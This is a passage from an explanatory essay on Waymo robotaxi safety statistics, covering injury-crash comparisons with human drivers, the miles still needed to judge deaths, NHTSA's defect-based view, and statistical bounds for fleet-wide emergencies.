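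This is a reasonable standard, but Waymo's lead is large enough to hold up under a much tougher comparison. If careful drivers in new cars had only a quarter of the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had about 14 or 15 over the same distance. A fleet no better than those drivers would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of having three or fewer. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 90 percent fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers of recent models and 92 percent fewer than all drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*.

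The record is much weaker on deaths. When Waymo had driven 25 or 30 million miles, Koopman said in the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* that nobody could yet know whether the cars saved lives. Waymo has now driven about ten times as far but says that is still too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, and even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required.

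When Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles, Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that the data resembled a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) replied that it was too soon to trust the trend. The medical comparison can also support the critics. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays the objection that a drug company cannot excuse harm in a cancer trial by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway.

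Slotkin is right that withholding a safer car leads to deaths or at least injuries, and the evidence about injuries on city streets is now strong. That evidence does not cover freeways, which the comparison leaves out, or snow, because Waymo's cities in the comparison get almost none.

### What a good average leaves open

Waymo argues that if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations people face in a lifetime of driving, their crash rate would not be so low. The argument has some force because the crash rate reflects every surprise the cars met in 271.3 million miles, whether or not anyone had listed it. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, no test can measure how the car handles each, but the crash rate still reflects their combined harm. That total may matter most to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis on ordinary streets in ordinary weather.

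The average does not show what the car will do in any particular rare situation. Suppose one such situation arises every 100 million miles, and the car seriously injures someone every time. That would add two or three crashes to Waymo's total, which would still be about 90 percent below the human figure. The car's good record elsewhere would not protect the people it met in that situation.

US regulators take this view too. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that NHTSA looks for defects that pose an unreasonable risk, and has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall. A company therefore has to fix a car that drives past stopped school buses, even if the car prevents many more injuries than it causes. This is sensible when the car can be repaired, because a repair can remove the defect and keep the benefit. If the only remedy is to take the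 cars off the road, the overall reduction in harm should count for much more.

A crash rate leaves out near misses, like those in the construction zones, and harm that occurs without a collision. For example, a car that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death.

Finally, some situations affect the whole fleet at once, and for those the number of miles is misleading. Hundreds of cars may drive thousands of miles during a power cut, but together they provide only one example of how the service copes with one. If a service has come through two citywide emergencies without serious trouble, n is 2. The 3/n approximation does not work for such a small n, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 78 percent on the chance that the next emergency will go badly. After ten good results, the bound would be 26 percent.

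Waiting for ten real emergencies would take too long, but a company could rehearse emergencies by simulating the fleet, cutting the power to different parts of the simulated city and having its real remote staff respond to the cars' requests for help. Thirty varied rehearsals without a failure would lower the bound to about 10 percent for emergencies like those rehearsed.
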